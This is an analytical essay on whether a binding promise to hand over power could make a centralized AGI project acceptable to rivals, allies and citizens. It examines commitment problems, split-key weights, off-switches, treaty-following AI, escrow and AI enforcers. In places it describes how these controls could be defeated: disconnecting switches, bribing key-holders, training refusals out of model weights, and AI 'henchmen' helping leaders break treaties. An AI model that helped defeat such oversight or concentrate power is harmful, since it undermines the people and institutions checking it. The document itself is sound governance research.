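# Would a credible promise to hand over power make a centralized AI project acceptable to rival states and the public?

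## The promise to give power back, and why others doubt it

A centralized AI project is a single national or multinational effort that holds a legal or practical monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Several private companies now compete at the front of the field, but proposals for government control have moved from specialist papers into ordinary politics. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objected to leaving it with oligarchs. A few months earlier, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had argued that every big technology brings calls for central management or state ownership, and that the United States should reject those calls for AI.

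A government could monopolize frontier AI training without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel firms to accept defence contracts. If the government used it to claim the computing power that frontier models need, nobody else could train one. She adds that it is unclear whether the law allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. Several states could also share a monopoly. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches a US-led coalition modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. The coalition's members would ban frontier training outside the project.

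Supporters of centralizing AI development give two reasons for it. With fewer developers in the race, each has less reason to skimp on safety work for fear of falling behind. And a developer with a secure lead can go slowly when going fast is most dangerous. They think this dangerous period begins around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a person can, and more cheaply. Such AI could speed up AI research, causing capabilities to leap ahead within months (an "intelligence explosion"). Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at that point could be hugely valuable.

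Neither benefit is certain. Forethought's 2024 paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says that merging the Western developers would reduce racing among them, but predicts that China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the results. A government might also find it politically harder to pause if it had justified the project to voters as the way to beat China. The paper tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do net harm, mostly because of its effect on the distribution of power.

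A promise to hand over power is necessary because others fear the project could keep it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that, if the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned one. Its leaders could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and block anyone else from catching up. They would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose their will on everyone else and keep doing so. They might give the power back, for example by publishing the models or passing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to political leaders, but that "would be the project's choice".

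A handover here means the transfer of control over the project's AI, and of the power it gives, from the project's leaders to a wider set of governments, institutions or people. A handover commitment is a promise to do this on stated terms, made before the project gains its power. The interim period runs from the start of the monopoly to the completed handover. This period could be long. Forethought's draft treaty is explicitly an interim arrangement, and the definitive one can wait until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. So the parties might settle the permanent terms only after the balance of power between them had changed.

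### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

War is destructive, so two states that know how a war would probably end should both prefer to divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. Political scientists have long asked why states sometimes fight anyway. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers one answer, which *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) made more general. A deal that both sides prefer to conflict can fail because one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. This commitment problem arises between states because no court or police force can make the stronger one keep its word.

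In an example with invented numbers, a host state and a rival share something worth 100 a year. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it for good, but the war permanently destroys a tenth of its value. Fighting is therefore worth 45 a year to each (half of 90). An even split gives each 50, so both prefer the split.

Now suppose the host is building an AI that will, from the second year, raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 percent. From then on it can expect 81 a year from fighting (nine tenths of 90), and it has no reason to settle for less. That leaves the rival at most 19. Over ten years the totals come out like this:

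| What happens | Host | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the even split | 500 | 500 |
| They fight in the first year | 450 | 450 |
| They split evenly for one year, then the host uses its new strength | 779 | 221 |

The rival can foresee the outcome in the last row, so it fights in the first year, while its chances are still even. The host couldn't prevent this by handing over the entire 100 in the first year, because the rival would still finish with only 271. Even 19 a year is generous, because in Fearon's version of the model the stronger state sets the terms and leaves the weaker one only what it could get by fighting, which here is 9.

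Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the change in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting. In this example, if the states look far enough ahead, that happens when the host's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to more than about 61 percent. A host whose chance rose only to 55 percent could live in peace with its rival without any special promise.

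Fearon stresses that the distrust comes from the situation. Neither side is greedy or deceived, and each understands the other's motives perfectly and would like to avoid the war. Fearon also argues, against a common view of preventive war, that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. A rival of an AI project could likewise believe it will never be invaded and still expect others to dictate terms to it for the rest of its history.

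The host also loses, because it gets 450 from the war and would have had 500 from the split. In the first year it would gladly bind itself if it could, but by the second year it would rather be free. A promise is therefore useful here only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that someone or something carries it out, or punishes a breach, without the later consent of the party that made it. This enforcer could be an AI system, a device or an institution. Fearon's article also mentions that the commitment problem may weaken if the sources of military power can reliably pass from one state to another, and that the rising state can then have its own reason to give some of them away.

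Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would create a shift of this size. Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, estimates a better than even chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A state that breaks a treaty ordinarily loses trade and allies, but a state with that kind of lead could ignore those losses, leaving everyone else to rely on its goodwill. Fearon himself disagrees. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, since a threatened power could resort to decoys, air-gapped command systems or smuggled bombs. If he is right, developing advanced AI first would bring no sudden leap in military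 power that would justify panic or attack. In the example, the host's odds might never reach 61 percent on the things a rival would go to war for.

That would be more comforting if states acted on the true odds. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a rival could attack to prevent an advantage that was never going to exist. The commitment problem can therefore arise even if its premise is false, as long as leaders believe it.

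A rival can have reason to hold back even if it is not certain that the host will keep its promise. In the example, the rival does better over ten years by holding back if it puts the chance that the host will honour the even split above about 82 percent. If it also thinks there is only an even chance that the AI will deliver the leap in power, 64 percent is enough. These figures apply only to the example, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also conclude that real adversaries need much less reassurance when they are unsure what AI can do, and what the United States would do with it, than when they are certain of the worst. They divide the means of reassurance into costly signals, which are acts whose cost shows or changes what a state will do later, and foreclosure guarantees, which remove the ability to break a promise and not just the wish to break it. They think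 it will be hard to reassure adversaries with signals in the hardest case, where the gain from cheating is enormous.

### Three audiences

The groups that would have to believe a promise to hand over power fear different things and have different ways of opposing the project.

Rival states can race, steal, sabotage or attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will forcibly stop one another from reaching superintelligence first, with cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing sites and their energy supply. Such attacks would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Forethought mentions a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as another possible response to a centralized American project. Reassurance is one way to prevent these responses. Mueller lists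 two others, making the sites hard to hit and threatening to retaliate, which a host government may well find more natural than promising to give anything up.

Allied states have economic leverage over the United States. The machines that print advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and other parts of the supply chain run through Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought lists what such countries could do if the United States meant to develop AGI alone. They could withhold chips and chipmaking equipment or sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a competing project of their own. The list also includes cyberattacks and war, so allies may end up acting as rivals. Forethought acknowledges that all of this looks far-fetched at present, but it would seem less so to governments that believed AGI was close and that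 missing it meant losing all say in their future.

The project's own public can vote, sue, strike or refuse to work. A monopoly that rested on a contested reading of the Defense Production Act would give litigants many grounds to sue. Refusal to work may have an effect sooner, because the project would depend on a small number of researchers, and Forethought suspects that some of the best would be reluctant to join a government effort. Citizens also face a commitment problem. Powell finds the same problem in models of coups and civil wars, and he counts the inability of one Congress to bind the next among its causes. Fearon argues in a 2025 chapter that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing for it would make little sense, because no accountability mechanism would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with such powers.

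A single promise may not reassure all three audiences. A plan to return control to Congress could satisfy American voters without reassuring Beijing. A plan to share control among allies might alarm Beijing further, since it would face a larger bloc. One audience also can't be relied on to enforce a promise made to another. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the country.

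All three audiences would also lose leverage as the project advances. A strike has little effect on a project whose AI does the strikers' jobs, and an embargo on chipmaking machines loses its force once the host can build its own. The audiences have the most leverage at the beginning, before they can know whether the promise will be kept.

### Accepting a project and merely not resisting it

In Fearon's model, the weaker state "acquiesces" when the stronger one has pushed its demands to the point where fighting would be no better than giving in. It gives in without agreeing that the demands are fair, and it will resist as soon as resistance becomes easier. People who accept a project as legitimate, by contrast, think its leaders have a right to run it on the stated terms, so they will cooperate even where they could easily obstruct it.

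Acquiescence is easy to mistake for acceptance, because neither involves open resistance. The mistake is especially likely here because resisting the project would become harder as it grew stronger during the interim period. Acquiescence would then spread even if nobody had come to think the arrangement just, so a calm interim period would be poor evidence that the promise had won anyone over. Forethought acknowledges that the small group of founding states in its own proposal is unrepresentative of, and unjust to, most of the world's population, but defends the choice as perhaps the only feasible one.

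How much acceptance a project needs depends on the audience. A rival's acquiescence may be enough. If the Chinese government thought an American monopoly outrageous but judged sabotage not worth the risk, it would still keep the peace. Allies and citizens have to do more than acquiesce, because the project needs their machines, money and labour, and people give these grudgingly to something they regard as an illegitimate seizure of power.

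### The price of being believed

Making the promise credible creates risks of its own. An enforcer able to compel leaders who hold a decisive strategic advantage must itself be very powerful, and somebody has to write its instructions. A handover that nobody can stop is already a modest case of lock-in, which means fixing a rule, goal or distribution of power so firmly that later actors cannot change it. If the terms were bad, or the wrong people had written them, the same mechanism could produce entrenchment, a form of lock-in in which nobody can remove the rulers. Without an enforcer, anyone who trusts in ordinary checks and balances still has to answer Forethought's question of what, concretely, would stop a project from ignoring them once it had the power to.

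The question is therefore how much a more credible promise to hand over power would change what rival states, allied states and the project's own public each do, and what risk of permanent rule would come with the means of making that promise credible. Asking only whether a credible promise would make a centralized AI project acceptable is too simple.

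## How AI could make a handover enforce itself

Promises to give up power have always depended on people to carry them out, and people can change their minds or lose a struggle with those who do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could end that dependence. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), they argue that AGI would let an institution preserve a detailed specification of its goals, carry it out competently and faithfully, and guard it against disruption. They have in mind institutions that last for millions of years, whereas a promise to hand over power only has to survive an interim period of a few years.

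A treaty's text can't record what its drafters would have thought about cases that never occurred to them. Forethought's lock-in paper gives the example of the Bible, whose authors nobody can now consult about new technologies. An AI could spend a long time with the people drafting a treaty and learn how they would apply each clause in many different edge cases. A stored copy of that AI could later judge cases that nobody had foreseen.

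Keeping copies in several countries protects against damage to any one of them. If each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong, and they go wrong independently, a majority of three will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 and a majority of five about once in 100,000. More copies don't help with a mistake they all share, such as misreading a clause the drafters explained badly.

Faithful execution is harder. Officials and soldiers have desires of their own, for survival or status, that can pull them away from their instructions. The paper suggests that designers could give AI fewer competing desires, test it in simulated crises and often reset it to a previously tested state. For a difficult decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the facts, and follow the majority. All this assumes that somebody has solved the alignment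 problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The paper expresses less confidence here than it does about preservation or defence, and it doesn't claim that such institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives. A handover device would have to work from roughly that moment, though it would need to last for far less time than the institutions in the paper.

As for disruption, an institution with enough AI workers would need no human soldiers or officials who might desert. If it also started with uncontested military and economic dominance, it could watch anyone capable of threatening it and keep spare copies of everything it needed. The paper also argues that it could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

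### Why human institutions fall short

Human institutions have managed parts of this. A constitutional court can preserve and interpret a rule for generations, but it relies on an army it doesn't command to protect that rule, and the army's officers choose whom to obey. Even a dictator who controls both the courts and the army eventually dies or falls to a coup or an invasion.

Forethought's paper reviews what has ended or changed past regimes. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession, when one leader dies and another takes over, did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, which suggests that most lose power in other ways. Many lose it because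 the army or the security forces join a coup or let it happen.

Reliance on human supporters is a weakness for constitutions as well as dictators. The officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd might also refuse to remove a president who stays past the end of his term. If AI did their jobs and faithfully followed a specification, neither refusal would occur, and the outcome would depend on the specification. The paper suggests, speculatively, that rivals who disagree about a great deal could therefore design AI systems together, write a compromise into them, and give them enough military power to enforce it. This would solve the commitment problem directly. Several less ambitious devices could solve part of it, and some need no trustworthy AI.

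### An imaginary handover

Suppose nine governments sign a treaty giving one project a five-year monopoly on frontier AI. The largest of the nine countries hosts the project. By the end of the fifth year, the host's leaders must place the AI under a council in which no government has a majority. The project succeeds. Three months before the deadline, the host's leaders announce that a crisis abroad makes a transfer unsafe, and that they will keep control of the AI until it has passed. If the treaty is only a signed text, the other eight governments can protest, but by now the host can probably ignore them.

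### Split keys and shared off-switches

Forethought's draft treaty, which also has nine founding members, includes two safeguards against a host that tries to take over. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). It would also put half of its computing power outside the United States and fit the data centres with off-switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. If the host broke the agreement, the other governments would decide whether to trigger these safeguards, which would stop the AI.

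Cryptographers can split a key in this way with a method called secret sharing. In the simplest version, any two holders can recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. If the treaty requires six holders, the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine.

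An AI has to be decrypted to run, however, so by the fifth year the project's data centres would be running unlocked copies. A lock that the governments opened only once, at the beginning, would no longer restrain anyone. The imaginary treaty would need another rule, such as requiring the chips to discard the key every month and not restart until six governments supply their parts again. If the leaders refused to leave, any four governments could withhold their parts, and the AI would stop within the month. The off-switches would work faster but be easier to defeat, because the host's soldiers could surround the data centres on their own soil and disconnect the switches there. They couldn't reach the switches abroad without an invasion.

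Split keys might even complete the handover. Six of the other eight governments could unlock a stored copy without the host and run it on the computers outside its territory, if the project had kept depositing up-to-date versions. The draft treaty's voting rules would let the United States block this, because releasing the weights takes two thirds of the votes and the United States has 52 percent. A treaty meant to guarantee a handover would have to remove that veto.

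The weak point is that the governments may be unwilling to switch off the project's AI. By the fifth year their own hospitals and power grids may run on it, so a shutdown would hurt their citizens as well as the host. The host already holds one part of the key and needs only five more, so it could offer five governments a private deal and leave the other three with nothing.

### AI that refuses

Another approach is to build the restraint into the AI's behaviour, so that enforcement doesn't depend on a foreign government being willing to act. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that loyally follow a government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. This would constrain the government indirectly, because its leaders couldn't use the agents to break the treaty.

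Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards one, the agent could look for treaty clauses that might apply and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it would consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body named in the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty. If that chance is above the limit set in the treaty, the agent would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative.

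In the imaginary handover, the agents would obey almost every order for five years. The day after the deadline, an order to lock the council out of the data centres would fail the check. The leaders would presumably argue that the treaty must allow delay in an emergency, and the agents would have to judge whether a crisis abroad counts as one. The treaty's drafters could make that judgment easier by allowing no exceptions, or by leaving the question to the arbitration body.

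Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that without treaty-following AI, leaders could break treaties using AI "henchmen", meaning agents that are loyal to their government and indifferent to the law. A leader who wants to break a treaty has usually needed the help of officials, who might object, leak the plan to a newspaper or worry about going to prison. AI henchmen would do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Treaty-following AI would restore some of the resistance that leaders can face from human officials.

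Their proposal adapts an earlier one by O'Keefe and colleagues for law-following AI, which would refuse orders that break the law in general. The difference between law and treaty matters a great deal for a handover. If the host's leaders control its legislature, they can pass a law extending their stay, and an AI that follows domestic law may then help them, but they can't rewrite a treaty alone. General laws may also be a poor fit for AI, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out, because an act that is harmless when a person does it can do damage at an AI's speed and scale. A treaty written specifically for AI agents could allow for that.

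AI can already read treaties fairly well. When lawyers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest in international law, the arguments received average to superior scores, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. It is less certain that an AI that reads a treaty correctly will obey it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that because developers train modern AI instead of writing it rule by rule, nobody can make unlawful conduct impossible in the way that ordinary software can block a user. *Mind The Gap* (2026) treats an AI's capacity to reflect on whether an action is legal, and to refuse if it isn't, as an assumption that still needs support.

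Even if the AI reliably refuses, the leaders have some ways around it. They could give the work to agents in another ministry that the treaty doesn't cover. If they hold the weights, they could train the refusals away with little compute, so treaty-following AI works much better alongside split keys. They could also train a new model. One possible answer, which Patell and Guest discuss, is to make each system refuse to help build any successor that won't carry the same restriction. They expect this to be extremely difficult, since the restriction would have to survive many generations of AI.

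### Deposits abroad

Escrow leaves the leaders free to stay in power but penalizes them if they do. The host deposits something valuable with a third party, which keeps it if the host breaks the treaty. Patell and Guest think computer chips are a promising deposit, because the host could house them in a country it doesn't control and still use them remotely. The country holding the chips decides whether the host has broken the treaty and, if so, can seize or destroy them.

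The deposit works only if the leaders would lose more by forfeiting it than they would gain by staying in power. In the previous section's invented example, the host gained 279 over ten years by breaking the even split. The deposit would have to be worth more than that, which is over five years of what the host earned by keeping the agreement. Advanced AI would make this harder, because a sum that looks huge before an economic boom may be trivial after it. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the host's economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more of, such as prized historical artefacts.

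They also worry about when to return the deposit. A host that has promised never to attack anyone could wait for its refund and attack the next day. A handover largely avoids this problem because it has an end. The third party can keep the chips until the council has control of the AI, and after that the host no longer has the power it promised to give up.

In the imaginary case, the leaders might try to take the chips back by force. The country holding the chips could destroy them as soon as it saw soldiers coming, so the leaders would have to surprise it and defeat the other governments at the same time. Quietly threatening that country beforehand might work better, because it has to be willing to act when the time comes, like the governments with the off-switches.

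### Automatic degradation

A machine could enforce a handover without anyone needing the courage to act. Patell and Guest describe automatic degradation, in which evidence of a breach causes a country's own key systems to lock or break. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. They cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would then return after a set time unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This prevented Iran's friends on the Council from using a veto to block sanctions, which they could have done if imposing them had required a vote.

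The same reversal would suit a handover. After the deadline, the project's systems would begin to lock unless the council confirmed that it had control. A deadline is a simpler trigger than a first strike by the host, which Patell and Guest mainly consider, because a machine can check whether a deadline has passed more easily than it can determine who started a war.

Somebody still has to choose what the machine does if it receives no message. If it locks the systems only when it receives proof of a breach, the leaders can try to block the proof. If it locks them unless it receives confirmation of the handover, the leaders would have to forge the confirmation, but a foreign enemy could cripple an honest host by jamming the real one. Patell and Guest think that blocking a signal may often be easier than faking one. If so, locking the systems by default makes it harder for the leaders to break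 their promise, but it also leaves the host more exposed to its enemies. A host that understood this would want a way to cancel the process, which dishonest leaders could also try to use.

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, explains why designers might want such a device to be simple. Her subject is bargaining between AI systems, but her point applies to a handover too. Outsiders can see how a simple automatic mechanism works, so they can believe in it, but it can't cope with events its designers didn't expect. Unusual weather, for example, has triggered nuclear warning systems and brought countries close to launching by mistake. She thinks simple mechanisms are well suited to threats of destruction and poorly suited to complicated agreements.

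More capable AI might allow a measured response. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which each side authorizes AI systems to retaliate if the other breaks a deal. It compares these systems with "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, but says they would probably be much less crude and able to match the response to the offence. Each side could also bind itself by installing the terms of the deal in AI that can damage its own side enough to make a breach unattractive. In the imaginary handover, the host's system might lock the research computers in the first week and the military ones in the second, then release both if the leaders completed the transfer. The system would have to judge what counts as completing the transfer, which would make it less simple than a plain switch and therefore harder for outsiders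 to trust.

### A jointly built enforcer

Forethought's paper on early agreements also describes a much stronger device, an impartial military that the United States and China could build together. AI systems bound to enforce the two countries' deal would control it, and it would be strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal. It would bind everyone who signed. If it determined that a signatory had breached the deal, it would use force to put the terms into effect.

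In the imaginary case, the enforcer might guard the data centres from the first day. When the deadline passes, it cancels the leaders' access and gives the council control. If the leaders send troops, the enforcer resists them. The leaders' claim of an emergency goes to several fresh copies of the AI that the nine governments trained to interpret the treaty.

States have never managed to build a world police force of this kind. Forethought's explanation is that capturing any enforcer powerful enough to matter becomes the biggest prize in politics. Forethought suggests that AI could change this, because the parties would design the enforcer's motives together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. Leskelä makes a similar argument about a jointly built arbitrator that would judge whether others meant to keep their promises. If several parties of similar ability watch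 its construction, none of them can easily add a secret bias. She warns that the arbitrator would have to stay far more capable than those it judges, so it would need to keep growing, and the burden might exceed what the parties gain from being able to trust each other.

This is a serious difficulty for an AI project, because an enforcer built in the first year must still be able to defeat the host in the fifth, after what may be the fastest technological progress in history. It would need the project's newest models and a large share of its chips throughout the interim. So the treaty would have to put the enforcer in physical control of the project well before anyone knew whether the leaders would leave. Forethought's author is unsure whether any combination of these devices would sustain a deal between great powers, though "more hopeful than not", and thinks leaders might find the most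 promising ones too strange to use.

A device will reassure people only if outsiders can check it for hidden overrides, including any changes the host made to the machine's surroundings before the inspectors arrived. Fixed terms can also turn out to be wrong. As GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* observes, the radical change that makes an early agreement worth having also makes it hard to write well.

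### Devices that disable and devices that command

A disabling device can only stop machines, withhold work or destroy property, whereas a commanding device can take control of machines and make people do things. Their effects differ most right after the leaders refuse to give up power.

| Device | What the leaders lose by staying | What it would still take to complete the handover |
|---|---|---|
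| Split keys and off-switches | The AI, except where they can defeat the locks | Six other governments unlock a copy and run it elsewhere |
| AI that refuses | The labour of every AI agent the treaty covers | The leaders give in, or somebody removes them |
| Deposits abroad | The deposit | The leaders decide that the loss is too great |
| Automatic degradation | The use of their own systems | The leaders give in while there is still something to hand over |
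| Jointly built enforcer | Control of the project | Nothing further |

Treaty-following AI could disable a government's means of blocking the handover just by refusing to lock out the council. It could also enforce the handover. Maas and Olasunkanmi allow for treaties that compel AI agents to act, and an agent that already ran the data centres could transfer control to the council against its own government's orders. If such agents also ran the army, they would in effect be the enforcer, although nobody had set out to build one.

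The two kinds of device also fail differently. If a disabling device goes off by mistake, the project loses its AI temporarily or permanently. That could be disastrous for a country that depends on it, but nobody gains power over anyone else. If a commanding device goes wrong, or someone captures it, there may be no force left that can oppose it. The fictional scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* includes an enforcer called Consensus-1, which holds two rival AI systems to fixed shares of space's resources, has its own robotic police, and rules the Earth.

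A rival state that mainly fears domination might be satisfied with a disabling device, because a project that has stopped working can't dominate anyone. Allies and citizens who expect to share in the AI need the project to keep running under new control. Threatening to disable it may be enough to make the leaders hand it over. But if they would rather see it disabled than give it up, only a commanding device, or a group of governments able to restart the AI elsewhere, can deliver what the treaty promised.

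## The case that a binding handover would win acceptance

Suppose that engineers could build the devices just described and that the devices worked. The argument for fitting them to a centralized AI project, pieced together from several writers, goes like this:

1. Other states, and many citizens, resist such a project mainly because they expect whoever runs it to dominate them.
2. If they believed a promise to hand over power, they would mostly stop expecting that.
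3. AI can make the promise believable, by carrying it out or punishing a breach whatever the leaders later want.
4. A binding promise would therefore reduce resistance, including racing, theft, sabotage and refusal to cooperate.
5. A project that meets less resistance has less reason to hurry, so it can afford to go slowly when speed is most dangerous.

The list takes for granted that the project's leaders would agree to bind themselves, and a good deal turns on whether they would.

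The first premise is easiest to defend for rival states. Even *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the fear that an opponent will gain a decisive strategic advantage as the core reason to race. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that states left out of the first AGI project will be more likely to steal its model weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack it if they think it may end up governing the world. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that the project should give these states large benefits and credible reassurance that it won't violate their sovereignty later, but they would be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over it. A country like China would therefore have few votes and would have to rely mostly on the reassurance.

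The premise applies less well to citizens, since some object to advanced AI for reasons a handover wouldn't address, such as losing their jobs.

The second premise can hold even if outsiders don't fully believe the promise, because adversaries who are unsure of the danger need less reassurance, as Patell and Guest argue.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill's January 2026 proposal for Forethought shows what such a promise might look like. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium, and presents it as work in progress from a line of research he doesn't plan to pursue further. He is sure that many of the details are wrong, and made them concrete so that others could criticize them. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum copy of the proposal, he says he has grown more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely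 that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that the chip supply chain depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to take part, and leaves out China because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Taiwan, China, other countries and the largest companies could later become ordinary members by buying shares. Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model unless the project approved it and could check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research.

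Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally by country and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy these shares, but only countries could vote.

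Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. These decisions include changes to the treaty, its enforcement, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and limits on the values the developers give the AI. MacAskill suggests, for example, that the limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

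If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would begin with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. That is just over two thirds, so only the second test, the founders' test, would stop it from making major decisions alone. The same would be true if companies bought all the shares on sale. But the founders' test appears only in MacAskill's summary of the proposal, not in the draft treaty text. Even if the test were restored, the United States could veto votes to enforce the treaty against itself, so the other founders would have to rely on the split keys and off-switches.

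Non-members would be in good standing if they verifiably hadn't trained models above the limit without permission and hadn't attacked a member, including by cyberattack. Those in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in AI-developed products. The members would also promise them a fair share of newly valuable resources, and pledge not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on their own soil. Countries that lost their good standing would lose all of this and be barred from AI-related trade.

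All these terms are interim, and the members would have to replace them within five years of AGI, or by 2045 at the latest. *AGI and World Government* explains that MacAskill wants a time limit because designing a good government for the world after AGI is very hard, and people should be able to do it better after more thought and with AI's help.

But this is a weak handover commitment, because the treaty promises only a negotiation and doesn't say what happens if the negotiation fails. On the last day, an enforcer would have nothing to enforce, except perhaps that the delegates keep negotiating. The drafters could fix this by naming a default that takes effect unless everyone has agreed on something else by then. For example, the project's keys could expire, or control could pass to a council in which no member has a majority.

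A project run by several governments might be safer even before any handover. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a footnoted copy of the same note, gives a very simplified model of why. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leader of a democracy will try to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would all have to join the plot, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600. This assumes that each leader's choice is independent of the others', which seems optimistic, since authoritarian politics can spread across several countries at once. A more serious problem is that the result depends on how many leaders have to cooperate, and under MacAskill's voting rules most decisions require only one.

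Under MacAskill's plan, rivals would also have to accept some alarming things at the start. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could later pause and resume development. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would be worth it. He also tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". That promise may be necessary to get the United States to join, but it could also put off officials in Beijing.

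### Why a guaranteed share can beat a gamble

Forethought's March 2026 paper on early agreements, by Fin Moorhouse, works through an example in which both sides want to share, even though each thinks it might win everything.

The United States and China each control 10 units of resources. If they make no deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each has an even chance of winning. If they make a deal, each gets 5,000 units for certain.

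The average result of the gamble is also about 5,000 units, so a state that valued every unit equally would hardly care which it got. Moorhouse assumes instead that states have what economists call logarithmic utility, which means that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 1 unit has a value of 0, 10 have a value of 1, 100 have a value of 2, and 10,000 have a value of 4.

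An even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2 on average, the value of 100 units. Each state should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and the deal offers 5,000. Together, the two states need only 200 units to be as well off as if they gambled, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over.

As one side pulls ahead, it will demand more. If its chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 4*p* to it, while an even split, 5,000 units, is worth about 3.7. The leader will therefore refuse an even split once 4*p* is more than 3.7, which means a chance of winning above about 92 percent.

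| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Some deal is always possible in this model, but the deals near the bottom of the table heavily favor the leader. At 99 percent, the leader insists on 91 percent of everything, and the other side would settle for barely more than it would have after losing. The leader would then reject a handover to a council that treated both sides as equals.

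Both sides also do better, on average, by settling early. Both can expect the odds to change, but neither has reason to think the change will favour it, because today's odds would already reflect any such reason. Suppose the odds are even now, and within a year one side will be at 90 percent. The two sides have 9,800 units to bargain over today but will have only 6,016 next year, whichever side is ahead.

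A side that is already ahead may still want to hold out if it would get the same fraction of the gains whenever it signed. Moorhouse answers that the other side can offer it a larger fraction to sign now, drawn from the gains that delay would have destroyed. So the leader at 80 percent in the table might sign, but it would probably want more than half of the gains.

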